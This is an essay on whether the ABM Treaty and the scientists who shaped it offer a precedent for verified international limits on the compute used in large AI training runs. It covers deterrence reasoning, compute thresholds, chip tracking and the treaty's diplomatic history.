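# The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent for expert-verified limits on AI training runs

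## The treaty, the training run and the argument from one to the other

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ABM Treaty) was a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Scientists in both countries had argued for such limits for years, and each government checked on the other mainly with satellites and other remote instruments. Some writers on AI governance see the treaty as a precedent. They suggest that if experts could help two hostile governments agree on limits that each could check, AI experts might be able to do the same for training runs, the very large computations that produce advanced AI models.

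### Why anyone would limit a defence

An ABM system consists of radars, launchers and interceptor missiles. A speaker told NATO's council in *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* that the system must detect, identify, intercept and destroy incoming missiles within minutes, while the attacker does everything possible to confuse it with decoys and multiple warheads. The American design of the mid-1960s, Nike-X, paired two interceptors. Spartan would fly out more than 400 nautical miles and attack warheads above the atmosphere. Sprint, a very fast-accelerating short-range missile, would wait until the attack was well inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fall away from the heavier warheads. In late 1966, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara described the system in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* and advised against building it to protect American cities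 from a heavy Soviet attack.

The advice rested on a theory of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. The key term in McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) is assured destruction, a reliable ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. McNamara reckoned that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. A first-strike capability is the power to eliminate the other side's means of retaliating. As long as neither country has that power, neither gains by attacking first. A nationwide defence threatens this arrangement even if it could not stop a full attack, because it would only need to stop the weapons that survive a first strike.

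A small example with invented numbers shows what follows. Country B has 100 warheads. A surprise attack by country A would destroy 60 of them, and B reckons that the remaining 40 are enough to deter A from trying. Now A builds 30 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. After a surprise attack only 10 of B's warheads would get through. To get back to 40, B needs 70 warheads to survive the attack, and if A can still destroy 60 per cent of whatever B has, that takes a force of 175. So 30 interceptors have led to 75 new warheads. A is no safer against retaliation than before, and if a war starts some other way, with B's force intact, 145 warheads now reach A where 100 would have. Matters are worse still for A if the interceptors turn out to work badly, since B cannot know that in advance and has to plan as though they work well. (McNamara told the same audience that American planners had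 to assume a "worst plausible case".)

McNamara's memorandum makes the same prediction about the real countries, that the Soviet Union would have to answer an American ABM system with more offensive forces and the United States would end up no better off. The United States was already reacting this way to the defence that the Soviet Union had begun to build around Moscow. McNamara's list of adjustments to American forces included a new missile with three independently aimed warheads and further work on "penetration aids", devices for getting through a defence, on which the United States had spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years. He called the pattern the "action-reaction phenomenon" in the speech that the U.S. Department of Defense released as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He objected there to a heavy system aimed at the Soviet Union but, as the title suggests, not to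 every ABM system. His memorandum had said that a limited one, at about $4 billion, might be worth having against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it came into force on 3 October. It barred both countries from building nationwide defences against strategic (long-range) ballistic missiles but allowed each two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, which a 1974 protocol cut to one site. In the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the two governments adopted the reasoning above, that limits on defences would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". The treaty had no end date, but President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave it, saying that it hindered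 defences against terrorists and "rogue states". The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*.

### What a limit on training would limit

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. A computer sets these parameters in a computation called a training run. It starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly runs examples from a body of data through the model, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. When the run ends, the developer has a finished model that people can copy and use. Using the model is called inference, and a single use takes only a tiny fraction of the computing that training took.

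Developers do this work on AI chips, which are processors built to carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. They house the chips in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and the fast connections that let thousands of chips work on one problem. Computing power is known in the field as "compute", and its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large quantities. FLOP measures the total work in a computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the machine that does it.

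FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse, and an agreement could use either. Suppose one chip performs 10^15 operations per second. Ten thousand such chips, running at full speed for 100 days, perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP (real clusters run well below full speed, so a real run would take longer). One thousand of the same chips could do the same work in 1,000 days. A ceiling in FLOP therefore applies to the training run, however long it takes, while a ceiling in FLOP/s applies to the data centre, whatever it is used for. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) define a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and they allow for both ways of stating it. All compute above the threshold then has to be checked in some way.

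The proposed limits apply to compute, rather than to something closer to what people worry about, such as a model's ability to help build a weapon, mostly because compute is the physical part of AI development. A model also depends on algorithms and data, but these are information, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, judges them harder to track than chips. A large training run needs many specialised chips in one place or a few, for weeks or months, along with the electricity to run them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls it a "reasonably visible industrial event" that leaves evidence before the model is complete.

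The chips also come from very few sources. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines on which the most advanced chip factories depend. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. That is a lot to track, but the chips ship from a handful of places, which is why people consider tracking each one from the factory to a known data centre.

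The proposals differ in how much they would forbid. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting how large training runs may be, so that nobody develops superintelligence too early. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime on that model, whose parts depend on one another. States would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. They would monitor chips to ensure that nobody used them for prohibited training, and track chip production so that new chips went only to monitored data centres. They would also restrict research that would weaken the threshold, such as work on training a model across many scattered sites or on making AI systems more capable in general. People could keep using existing models.

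Daley considers a milder rule for the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size, and such a run would be a violation only if its developer failed to declare it and submit it to monitoring. This would give each side warning of the other's large runs while allowing development to continue. Both rules need much the same verification methods, because both depend on finding out whether a large run is taking place.

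### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

People often use "verification" to mean everything that happens after an agreement is signed, but it helps to separate three activities because experts play a different role in each.

Monitoring means gathering data, such as satellite photographs of a missile site or meter readings of the power a data centre draws. Verification includes monitoring, but also requires judging from the data whether the other party is keeping the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. Enforcement is what the other parties do when they conclude that someone has broken the agreement. Daley's examples for AI are tighter inspections and suspending access to each other's markets.

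Daley illustrates the gap between data and judgement with the negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each figure reflected a government's view of how much doubt it could accept and how many foreign inspectors it would tolerate, not a seismologist's calculation. In the end the two sides signed a treaty that left out underground tests. Better instruments can reduce the doubt, but somebody still has to decide how much of the remainder is acceptable. For a compute threshold, that means deciding how large an undeclared run the system must be able to catch, how quickly, and with what probability.

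Speed matters because of breakout, the arms control term for moving from compliance to a significant violation so fast that the other side cannot respond in time. With AI, the danger point is the end of the training run. A government that learns of a prohibited run only after the model exists and has been copied can do little about it, so enforcement requires a warning while the run can still be stopped.

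The judgement can also be divided by where the evidence comes from. An agreement would normally require each party to declare its large data centres. Baker and colleagues distinguish between confirming that declarations about the use of large-scale compute (thousands of AI chips running for several months) are accurate and confirming that there is no undeclared use, whether in a known data centre or a secret one. At a declared facility, an inspector may be able to read instruments and examine records. A government first has to find a secret facility, and for that it relies on informants, intelligence agencies and its "national technical means", the treaty-makers' term for a state's own remote monitoring equipment, such as satellites and radars.

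### How the precedent reached AI

The part of the argument about experts goes back to the political scientist Emanuel Adler, whose *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traced the ABM Treaty to the ideas of an American "epistemic community". In his account, the US government adopted these ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union. An epistemic community is a network of people with recognised expertise on a policy issue. They may come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy they want adopted. In the missile case, the belief about cause and effect was roughly the one in the example of countries A and B.

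Maas (2019) applied this to AI in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* One of the three lessons Maas draws from the control of nuclear weapons is that organised epistemic communities can effectively catalyse arms control. The others are that norms, once institutionalised, can slow the spread of a weapon, and that many military uses of AI will remain prone to the accidents that come with any complex system, which makes promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. In a comment on an Effective Altruism Forum post about Adler's article, Maas mentions having drawn on it for lessons on the governance of military AI. Maas was writing about military uses of AI, though, and checking a limit on autonomous weapons is very different from checking a limit on training runs.

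Baker's 2023 report moved the comparison to training. Baker cited Maas among the earlier writers who had used nuclear arms control as a case study for AI, and noted that none of them seemed to have looked closely at how states verified the nuclear agreements. Baker reviews treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests, and American-Soviet arms limitation treaties, including the ABM Treaty, and considers what their record implies for the feasibility of rules on training with very large numbers of AI chips. The report concludes that the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those states had managed in the nuclear case, provided that somebody first develops affordable ways to check chips without exposing the secrets on them, and that states set up an initial, incomplete verification system that they can extend when there is political will.

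By 2026, papers on AI governance regularly drew on both the ABM Treaty's approach to verification and the role of experts in arms control. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and finds that every clause forbidding interference with national technical means, including the ABM Treaty's, belongs to a bilateral treaty. It suggests that a multilateral AI treaty should also have such a clause, to protect the monitoring of compute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) counts the ABM Treaty among the achievements of arms control. It argues that AI researchers must take a leading part in research on arms control for military AI, because the existing field is not ready for the problems AI brings.

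### The argument in five premises

Put the part about experts together with the part about checking, apply both to training runs, and the argument goes like this:

1. Experts helped to bring about the ABM Treaty. Scientists and strategists worked out why limits on defences would serve both countries, and their reasoning influenced what the governments did.
2. The experts' technical knowledge shaped the limits themselves, so that the treaty restricted things that each side could check.
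3. The checking worked well enough. Each government could tell, with a tolerable amount of doubt and in time to respond, whether the other was keeping to the treaty.
4. States can limit training compute and check the limit in a similar way, because a large training run needs many specialised chips and the data centres to house them.
5. AI has, or could have, an expert community comparable to the one that worked on missile defence.

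The conclusion is that technical experts could make limits on large AI training runs verifiable.

The second premise matters because the argument needs the scientists, or knowledge that came from them, to have played a part in drafting the treaty. If they had only persuaded politicians that an ABM treaty was a good idea, the history would not be evidence about whether experts can make a limit checkable. The phrase "in a similar way" in the fourth premise allows for different instruments. Baker has in mind mechanisms built into the chips, with inspectors to confirm that nobody has tampered with them, which is very different from photographing a radar from orbit. But the result must still be a judgement about compliance that both governments can rely on. "Comparable", in the fifth premise, presumably covers the features on Adler's list and also some standing with governments, since a community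 that no minister consults could not play the role the argument requires, even if its members agreed on everything.

The five premises also need an assumption, often left in the background, that the governments concerned want a limit, or would want one if they could trust each other to keep it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues set political feasibility aside and ask what inspections a treaty would need. Baker treats verification as only one of the things that could make an agreement fail. Daley makes the assumption explicit for declared training runs, saying that the United States and China must each value warning of what the other is doing more than the chance to surprise it. Daley considers this plausible if neither expects a small lead in AI to turn into a lasting monopoly. A government that did expect this, and believed it was ahead, would have no reason to let anyone monitor its data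 centres, however good the instruments.

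## How far scientists brought about the ABM Treaty

Many scientists argued against missile defences in the 1960s, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit them. That sequence alone is weak evidence that the scientists brought about the treaty, because politicians had their own reasons to want one and some scientists supported the defences. To credit the opponents, we need to know what sort of group they were and find cases where someone changed their mind, or a government changed its policy, because of their arguments.

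### What makes experts an epistemic community

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of the journal issue that carried Adler's article, set out the four features of an epistemic community. The American opponents of missile defence fit them roughly as follows:

- **Principled beliefs:** preventing a nuclear war mattered more than being able to win one.
- **Causal beliefs:** no defence could protect cities from a determined attacker, and building one would set off McNamara's action-reaction phenomenon.
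- **Notions of validity:** physicists and strategists both relied on calculations of how many warheads would get through a defence and what each side would have to spend.
- **A common policy enterprise:** they wanted an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit defences.

Jack Ruina, an engineer who ran the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency in the early 1960s, explained part of the causal belief in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986*, a recording in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. A defence that shoots down a tenth of the bombers on every raid works well against conventional bombs, because a fleet of 100 falls to 90, then to 81, and wears out before it can do decisive damage. But if each bomber carries a nuclear weapon, 90 get through on the first raid, and any one of them can destroy a city.

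Interest groups also want particular policies, but their members need not share causal beliefs. Haas suggests that if evidence undermined an epistemic community's causal beliefs, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would not. Members of a profession share training and methods but not necessarily values. In the 1960s, some physicists designed interceptors while others campaigned against them. Government agencies, according to Haas, work largely to preserve their missions and budgets.

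An advisory panel can bring a community of experts into government, even though an official appoints the panel and its members may agree on very little. The eighteen members of President Eisenhower's first Science Advisory Committee included Hans Bethe, George Kistiakowsky, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who all later opposed deploying an ABM system. Such access does not guarantee influence, however. Haas warns that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, but adds that these experts may still change the policy.

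### Adler's thesis

*The emergence of cooperation* follows the idea of arms control from American experts to the US government, then to Soviet experts, and finally into the ABM Treaty.

The idea of arms control took shape between about 1958 and 1960. Its proponents proposed that rivals agree on which kinds of weapons to keep, so that neither would be tempted to strike first, whereas older disarmament plans aimed to get rid of weapons. Some arms controllers were economists and mathematicians connected with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter's studies there had made the vulnerability of American bombers and missiles the central worry. Others were physicists who had long advised the military. The journal *Daedalus* devoted its autumn 1960 issue to arms control, and an expanded version sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, which was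 unprecedented for such a specialised work.

Technical work seems to have changed minds within the group. Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, was staff director of the Gaither study, a 1957 review of American defences. He later wrote that its conclusions convinced him that nobody could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war.

Adler's second step, the government's adoption of the idea, depends heavily on McNamara. His 1966 memorandum and 1967 speeches contain almost all of the group's causal belief, but they do not show where he got it, and he had other reasons to resist an expensive weapon. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that President Lyndon Johnson, who was paying for the Vietnam War and a large domestic programme, wanted to avoid an ABM race because it would be costly and unpopular. It is fair to say that the experts supplied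 McNamara's argument, but it is harder to know whether he would have opposed the system without it.

Adler's most ambitious claim is that the idea spread to the Soviet Union, and the evidence for that claim is the hardest to assess.

### Udaipur, Dubna and the Soviet Foreign Ministry

The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War as private individuals. The twelfth met in Udaipur, India, from 27 January to 1 February 1964. Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper there on missile defence and the arms race.

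Gell-Mann, in *Meeting Millionshchikov*, a recording from 1997, recalls that the Americans showed the paper to the Soviet delegation first, as a courtesy. At breakfast the next day the delegation's leader, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told them it was "completely crazy". People who recognised him in Moscow asked what Soviet scientists could do to protect them from American missiles, he said, and he told them that Soviet science would build a defence. If the Soviet government gave up on that, it would not get a single vote at the next election. (The Americans tried not to laugh too loudly.)

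That summer Gell-Mann attended a particle physics conference at Dubna, near Moscow. In another recording for the oral history archive Web of Stories, he says he was sitting alone in the cafeteria when Millionshchikov, who did not work on particle physics, came in and went from table to table looking for him. Millionshchikov reminded him of the paper, said "Well, it's not so crazy", and left for Moscow. As far as Gell-Mann could tell, Millionshchikov had made the trip to deliver that message.

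This is unusually direct evidence of a changed mind, but it should be discounted somewhat. Gell-Mann was speaking thirty-three years later and got some details wrong. He named Carl Kaysen as a third author, though the published proceedings list only two, and he dated the Glassboro summit to 1965 instead of 1967. He also concluded from the visit that somebody had got the ideas into the Soviet establishment, which is a lot to infer from one remark. Millionshchikov may not have changed his mind at all. He gave his breakfast speech in front of Soviet colleagues, most of whom Gell-Mann thought were afraid to speak, and it may not have reflected his private opinion.

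The dates further complicate the scientists' role. *On Libya Antimissile defense* (Timerbaev, 2023), the memoirs of a Soviet diplomat who worked on the question, dates what seems to have been the first American appeal to 16 January 1964, eleven days before the Udaipur conference opened. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and McNamara raised with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the idea that both countries give up ABM systems. So when Millionshchikov read the paper, his government already had much the same proposal from Washington. The Americans at Udaipur also had government ties. Ruina had run a Pentagon agency, and Kaysen had just left the White House, where he was deputy to the national security adviser, so a Soviet reader could reasonably have taken their paper for a message from the US government. This evidence fits Adler's sequence, in which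 the government adopts the idea before it spreads, but makes it hard to tell how much the scientists achieved by persuasion and how much by seeming to speak for Washington.

Timerbaev also describes how the idea became a question of Soviet policy. Kirill Novikov, a department head at the Foreign Ministry, had him collect every American approach on the subject, including those made to Soviet scientists in the Pugwash movement. In late 1965 or early 1966, Timerbaev had enough material to take the matter to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Gromyko struck a three-month deadline from a note asking the leadership to have the relevant agencies work out a position, then signed it. "A brouhaha then erupted", Timerbaev writes. Aleksandr Shchukin, a chief thinker behind the Soviet ABM programme who later helped to negotiate the treaty's radar limits, called him to the Kremlin several times to ask,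 with some sarcasm, how anyone could forbid defence.

On 18 March 1966 Dobrynin received instructions to sound out the Americans on limiting ABM systems, in a package with limits on offensive weapons. Foster was unenthusiastic about the package. This was a change in Soviet policy, since two years earlier Moscow's only position on the subject was that defence was good. The Pugwash reports and the official approaches both contributed to the change, and Timerbaev does not say which counted for more. He attributes Novikov's interest to his beliefs that an effective national defence was virtually impossible to build and that attempts to build one would provoke more offensive weapons. The American scientists held the same beliefs, but Novikov, a diplomat, could have reached them on his own.

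### The Doty group

Longer conversations took place in a committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that its members called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. Outsiders called it the Doty group, after Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist. *RG XXI-B*, the Academy's guide to the committee's archive, records that Richard Leghorn and then Donald Brennan tried to organise it in 1961 and 1962, and that Doty became chairman in 1963, secured funding from the Ford Foundation and stayed until the project ended in 1975. Adler dates its first meeting with Soviet counterparts to 1965.

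The people who attended had unusual access to power. A list of participants at the National Security Archive shows that Millionshchikov chaired the Soviet side, which included Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme. The Americans included George Rathjens, a weapons analyst, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, who would soon direct arms control policy for Nixon. According to Gell-Mann, in *A meeting in Moscow*, Doty, Kaysen and Kistiakowsky also discussed missile defence with senior Soviet science officials and, he thought, a member of the Politburo, the committee that ruled the country. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, he says the idea "caught hold a little bit in both governments".

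Frank von Hippel, a physicist who took part in later exchanges of this kind, gives them more credit. In Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), he writes that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov heard the American case in 1964 and then helped persuade their government of it, citing Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat who served with the American delegation to the arms talks. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* describes a letter that a group of Soviet scientists sent to American colleagues after President Reagan proposed a new missile defence in 1983. The letter recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that such defences would be futile and counterproductive. The Soviet scientists hoped to enlist the Americans against Reagan's plan, so they had a reason to be generous about the Americans' earlier influence, but they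 were also in a position to know what their own senior colleagues had believed.

The fullest case for the scientists' influence in Moscow is Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, a study of networks of scientists and doctors that crossed the Cold War divide. Evangelista contends that these networks influenced Soviet policy even though officials in both countries were inclined to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. The *Physics Today* reviewer found the argument powerful. On missile defence, Evangelista traces both the research on interceptors and the growing understanding that defences might make the arms race worse. His argument helps explain how private conversations could matter in a dictatorship. In a centralised state very few people have to be persuaded, and a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences could reach some of them. Shchukin could reach them too, however, which complicates the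 argument.

The persuasion appears to have been far from complete. Time's *Arms Control* reported on a paper that Rathjens and Kistiakowsky, who had both taken part in these exchanges, published shortly before the arms talks began in 1969. They argued that the two countries still differed so much in their basic assumptions about defence that they would struggle to find common ground. If Soviet thinking had already converged on the American theory, these two should have been among the first to notice.

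### Glassboro and *Scientific American*

In June 1967 Johnson and McNamara met the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara argued for limiting ABM systems, but Kosygin rejected the idea. As Timerbaev says, Soviet leaders were still publicly opposing such limits, three years after Millionshchikov's trip to Dubna and more than a year after Dobrynin's cautious sounding. Kosygin either did not share the Soviet scientists' views on limits or was not ready to voice them.

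On the American side, McNamara accepted most of the experts' reasoning, but the administration deployed an anti-missile system anyway. Three months after lecturing Kosygin, he announced Sentinel, the limited system against China that his memorandum had left room for. Johnson feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back while the Soviet Union built its own system. In the middle of 1968 the two governments agreed to hold talks on both offensive and defensive weapons, but Soviet and allied troops then invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not open until late 1969.

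Sentinel moved the argument out of private meetings. In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems" in *Scientific American*. Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, and Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. They explained to a general audience why even a modest opponent could defeat the system. Spartan would have to intercept warheads above the atmosphere, where a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead and is hard to tell from one. An attacker could also release clouds of fine wire to confuse the radars, or explode a warhead high up to blind them. They added that Sentinel would feed the arms race with the Soviet Union, even though it was supposed to be aimed at China.

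This article is hard to connect to any one person's change of mind. It mattered because it put the technical case into print with the authority of two weapons scientists behind it. People with no access to secret studies could then use that case, and senators soon did.

### The Senate in 1969

Nixon took office intending to deploy some kind of ABM system. In March 1969 his administration replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which had the same radars and interceptors but used most of them to defend the silos of Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. The full plan had twelve sites. The change of purpose met some of the objections, because residents near several cities had protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and because defending missiles threatens an opponent less than defending cities does.

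Scientists testified on both sides in the hearings that followed. The political scientist Michael Brenner, whom Adler quotes, thought that witnesses separated the questions science could settle from those that called for judgement, and thereby discredited the simple assumption that more arms meant more security, on which earlier administrations had relied. That August the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour.

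The opponents had lost, but Maurer shows how the close vote changed American policy. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better ABM system than the Soviet Union could build. By the autumn they had concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites in the near future, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would allow the United States. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed limits of one or two sites a side, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted the principle of low limits.

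This is the best evidence that the domestic campaign against ABM affected the treaty, but the officials concerned had not changed their minds about missile defence. The policy changed because Congress had become less likely to fund ABM sites, and it started to change back as soon as the prospects for funding improved. In the summer of 1970 the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites if they protected missile fields. Laird and Packard regretted the April offer, and in 1971 the Defense Department pressed for an agreement giving the United States four ABM sites to the Soviet Union's one.

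It is harder to say how much the scientists contributed to the 50–50 split in the Senate. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, treats the Senate fight as part of a broader revolt, set off by the Vietnam War, against Cold War military commitments, though he notes that critics also attacked the system as expensive and unworkable. Because the vote was tied, changing one senator's vote was enough to decide the outcome, and the scientists and the war each probably changed at least one.

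### Experts on both sides

The strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured ABM, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public or advised the government part-time on defence opposed it. The minority included some formidable people. The two sides quarrelled most bitterly over a question that seemed to be a matter of arithmetic.

Safeguard was meant to protect Minuteman missiles, so it mattered how many of the roughly 1,000 would survive a Soviet surprise attack in the mid-1970s without it. In 1969 Rathjens, by then at MIT, told the Senate that about a quarter would, or 250 missiles. Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND had made vulnerability the central problem of American strategy, put the figure at about 5 per cent, or 50 missiles. They used similar methods but different assumptions about how much blast a silo could withstand, how powerful the Soviet warheads would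 be, and whether the attacker could quickly redirect missiles to replace any that failed at launch.

After the vote, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, the professional body for this kind of analysis, to examine how the experts on both sides had conducted themselves. Rathjens and other opponents of Safeguard declined to cooperate, arguing that the society had no business judging a political debate. In 1971 the society's committee largely sided with Wohlstetter and found serious faults in the opponents' calculations. It did not decide whether the country should build Safeguard, and its report divided the society's members.

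By Haas's criteria, the episode is a problem for Adler's thesis but does not refute it. The two men must have shared a notion of validity to argue in such detail over the same calculation, yet they reached different answers. Even if Rathjens was wrong about the silos, he could have kept the belief that mattered most. He and his allies could reply that American submarines and bombers would deter an attack even if few Minuteman missiles survived, and that Safeguard was too small to save many of them. Adler himself describes the arms controllers as several factions with common ground against shared rivals, and the alliance was loose. Brennan, for example, edited one of the founding books of arms control and tried to organise the joint study with the Soviets in 1962, but Maurer counts him among the theorists who wanted to use arms control to limit Soviet military advantage.

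The action-reaction account of the arms race, which was central to the scientists' case, is still disputed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that it has survived mainly because few people know how the two countries really behaved. If that is right, the scientists may have helped bring about the treaty with a mistaken theory. Their claim to have influenced events would still stand, but the treaty would be a less reassuring precedent for limits on AI training.

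### Other reasons for a treaty

Adler accepts that Soviet leaders had several motives beyond any new understanding of deterrence. They thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, and they wanted recognition as equals, better relations with the West, and money to spend elsewhere. Timerbaev also stresses the cost, calling a nationwide missile defence a futile expense of billions of roubles.

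The timing helps somewhat to separate these explanations. Dobrynin's sounding in March 1966 came a year and a half before the United States decided to deploy anything, so it could have reflected fear of what American engineers might build, but not fear of a system already under construction. In 1966 Moscow wanted to discuss defensive and offensive weapons as a package. By 1970, when Safeguard was funded and the Soviet missile force was growing fast, Moscow wanted a treaty on ABM systems, while the Americans insisted on offensive limits. That reversal looks much more like a response to the military balance than the gradual acceptance of a theory. New beliefs probably helped make Moscow willing to consider an ABM treaty, and American technology probably made the treaty urgent.

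On the American side, Cameron argues that the search for strategic stability cannot by itself explain how the negotiations began or went. Nixon wanted an ABM programme partly so that he could trade it for a halt to the Soviet missile build-up. By late 1970 the arms talks had stalled, there was no way out of Vietnam short of capitulation, and his approach to China had produced nothing. He needed a success, so the White House sped up the talks. This led to the announcement on 20 May 1971 that the two countries would agree on ABM systems together with "certain measures" on offensive weapons. Nixon privately doubted the deal he signed a year later, but he defended it in public with the arms controllers' argument that an arms race was wasteful and dangerous. He may be an example of the kind of leader Haas warned about, who uses experts' ideas to justify a decision made on other grounds.

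Public protest has a weaker claim to having brought about the treaty. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, summarises his earlier research on American movements, including the protests against ABM in the late 1960s. He found that protest could put arms control on a government's agenda and later help to get a treaty ratified, but had little influence on the details once serious negotiations had started. This fits the ABM case reasonably well. Experts could still shape a treaty by writing those details, but they would be experts inside the delegations.

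Maurer argues that different officials supported the treaty for different reasons. Gerard Smith, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the secretary of state, William Rogers, wanted to stop a weapon they thought inherently dangerous. Laird and Packard wanted to restrain the Soviet Union until Congress became more supportive. Kissinger, despite his time in the Doty group, told Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The treaty gave each of them something by limiting deployment immediately and indefinitely, while allowing research and including a right to withdraw.

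Maurer's account exposes a weakness in the argument from shared beliefs. A government can want a treaty of this kind because it fears the other side's defences and doubts that it can build enough of its own to come out ahead, even if it does not accept the scientists' strange-sounding conclusion that its own defences would make it less safe. Laird and Packard reached their position that way, and some Soviet leaders may have too. But the rival explanations do not easily explain why the subject came up so early. American officials were already proposing to give up defences in January 1964, before Vietnam had turned the Senate against new weapons and before either country had a working system. Adler's community is by far the most likely source of the idea.

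### Changing beliefs and supplying the means to check

There is decent evidence that scientists changed beliefs about whether missile defences were desirable, but it is weaker for people nearer the top of each government. The evidence is strong for the American experts themselves and good for McNamara's public reasoning. For the senior Soviet scientists, it consists of Gell-Mann's story, the later letter, and von Hippel's account. For the Soviet leaders, there is little evidence beyond their eventual signing of the treaty, which they had other reasons to do. Laird and Packard never accepted that missile defences were undesirable, and the belief did not last in Washington. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, observes that the two countries had swapped positions within twenty years, with the United States promoting a new missile defence in the 1980s and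 the Soviet Union defending the treaty.

The claim that scientists supplied the means of verification matters more for AI, but this history supports it much less. The Udaipur paper dealt with the dangers of deploying defences. Garwin and Bethe explained how to get through them, and the witnesses of 1969 argued about whether Safeguard would work and what it was for. None of this work was mainly about how one country would know what the other had built. The test ban is a closer match for the role AI experts are supposed to play, because in 1958 governments sent scientists to a Conference of Experts in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. Even then, the dispute over inspections continued after the scientists had finished their work.

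Scientists had helped to develop the most important satellites for checking compliance, which were already in orbit by the time of the ABM talks. Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera and a member of Eisenhower's first Science Advisory Committee, was an early champion of American spy planes and reconnaissance satellites. But he and his colleagues wanted to find Soviet bombers and missiles, and they began years before anyone proposed an ABM treaty. The negotiators could use satellites that intelligence agencies had paid for and would have wanted anyway.

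Verification did come up inside the Nixon administration, but the United States knowingly chose a treaty that was harder to verify than a complete ban on ABM systems. Officials who wanted a complete ban argued that it would be easier to verify because it would rule out testing as well as deployment, making secret cheating all but impossible. Their opponents in the Defense Department generally agreed that a treaty allowing some deployment and testing would be harder to verify, but insisted on one to preserve the technology. U.S. negotiators then had to define, in technical detail, which radars and missile tests would count as violations.

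## How the treaty limited things that could be seen from outside

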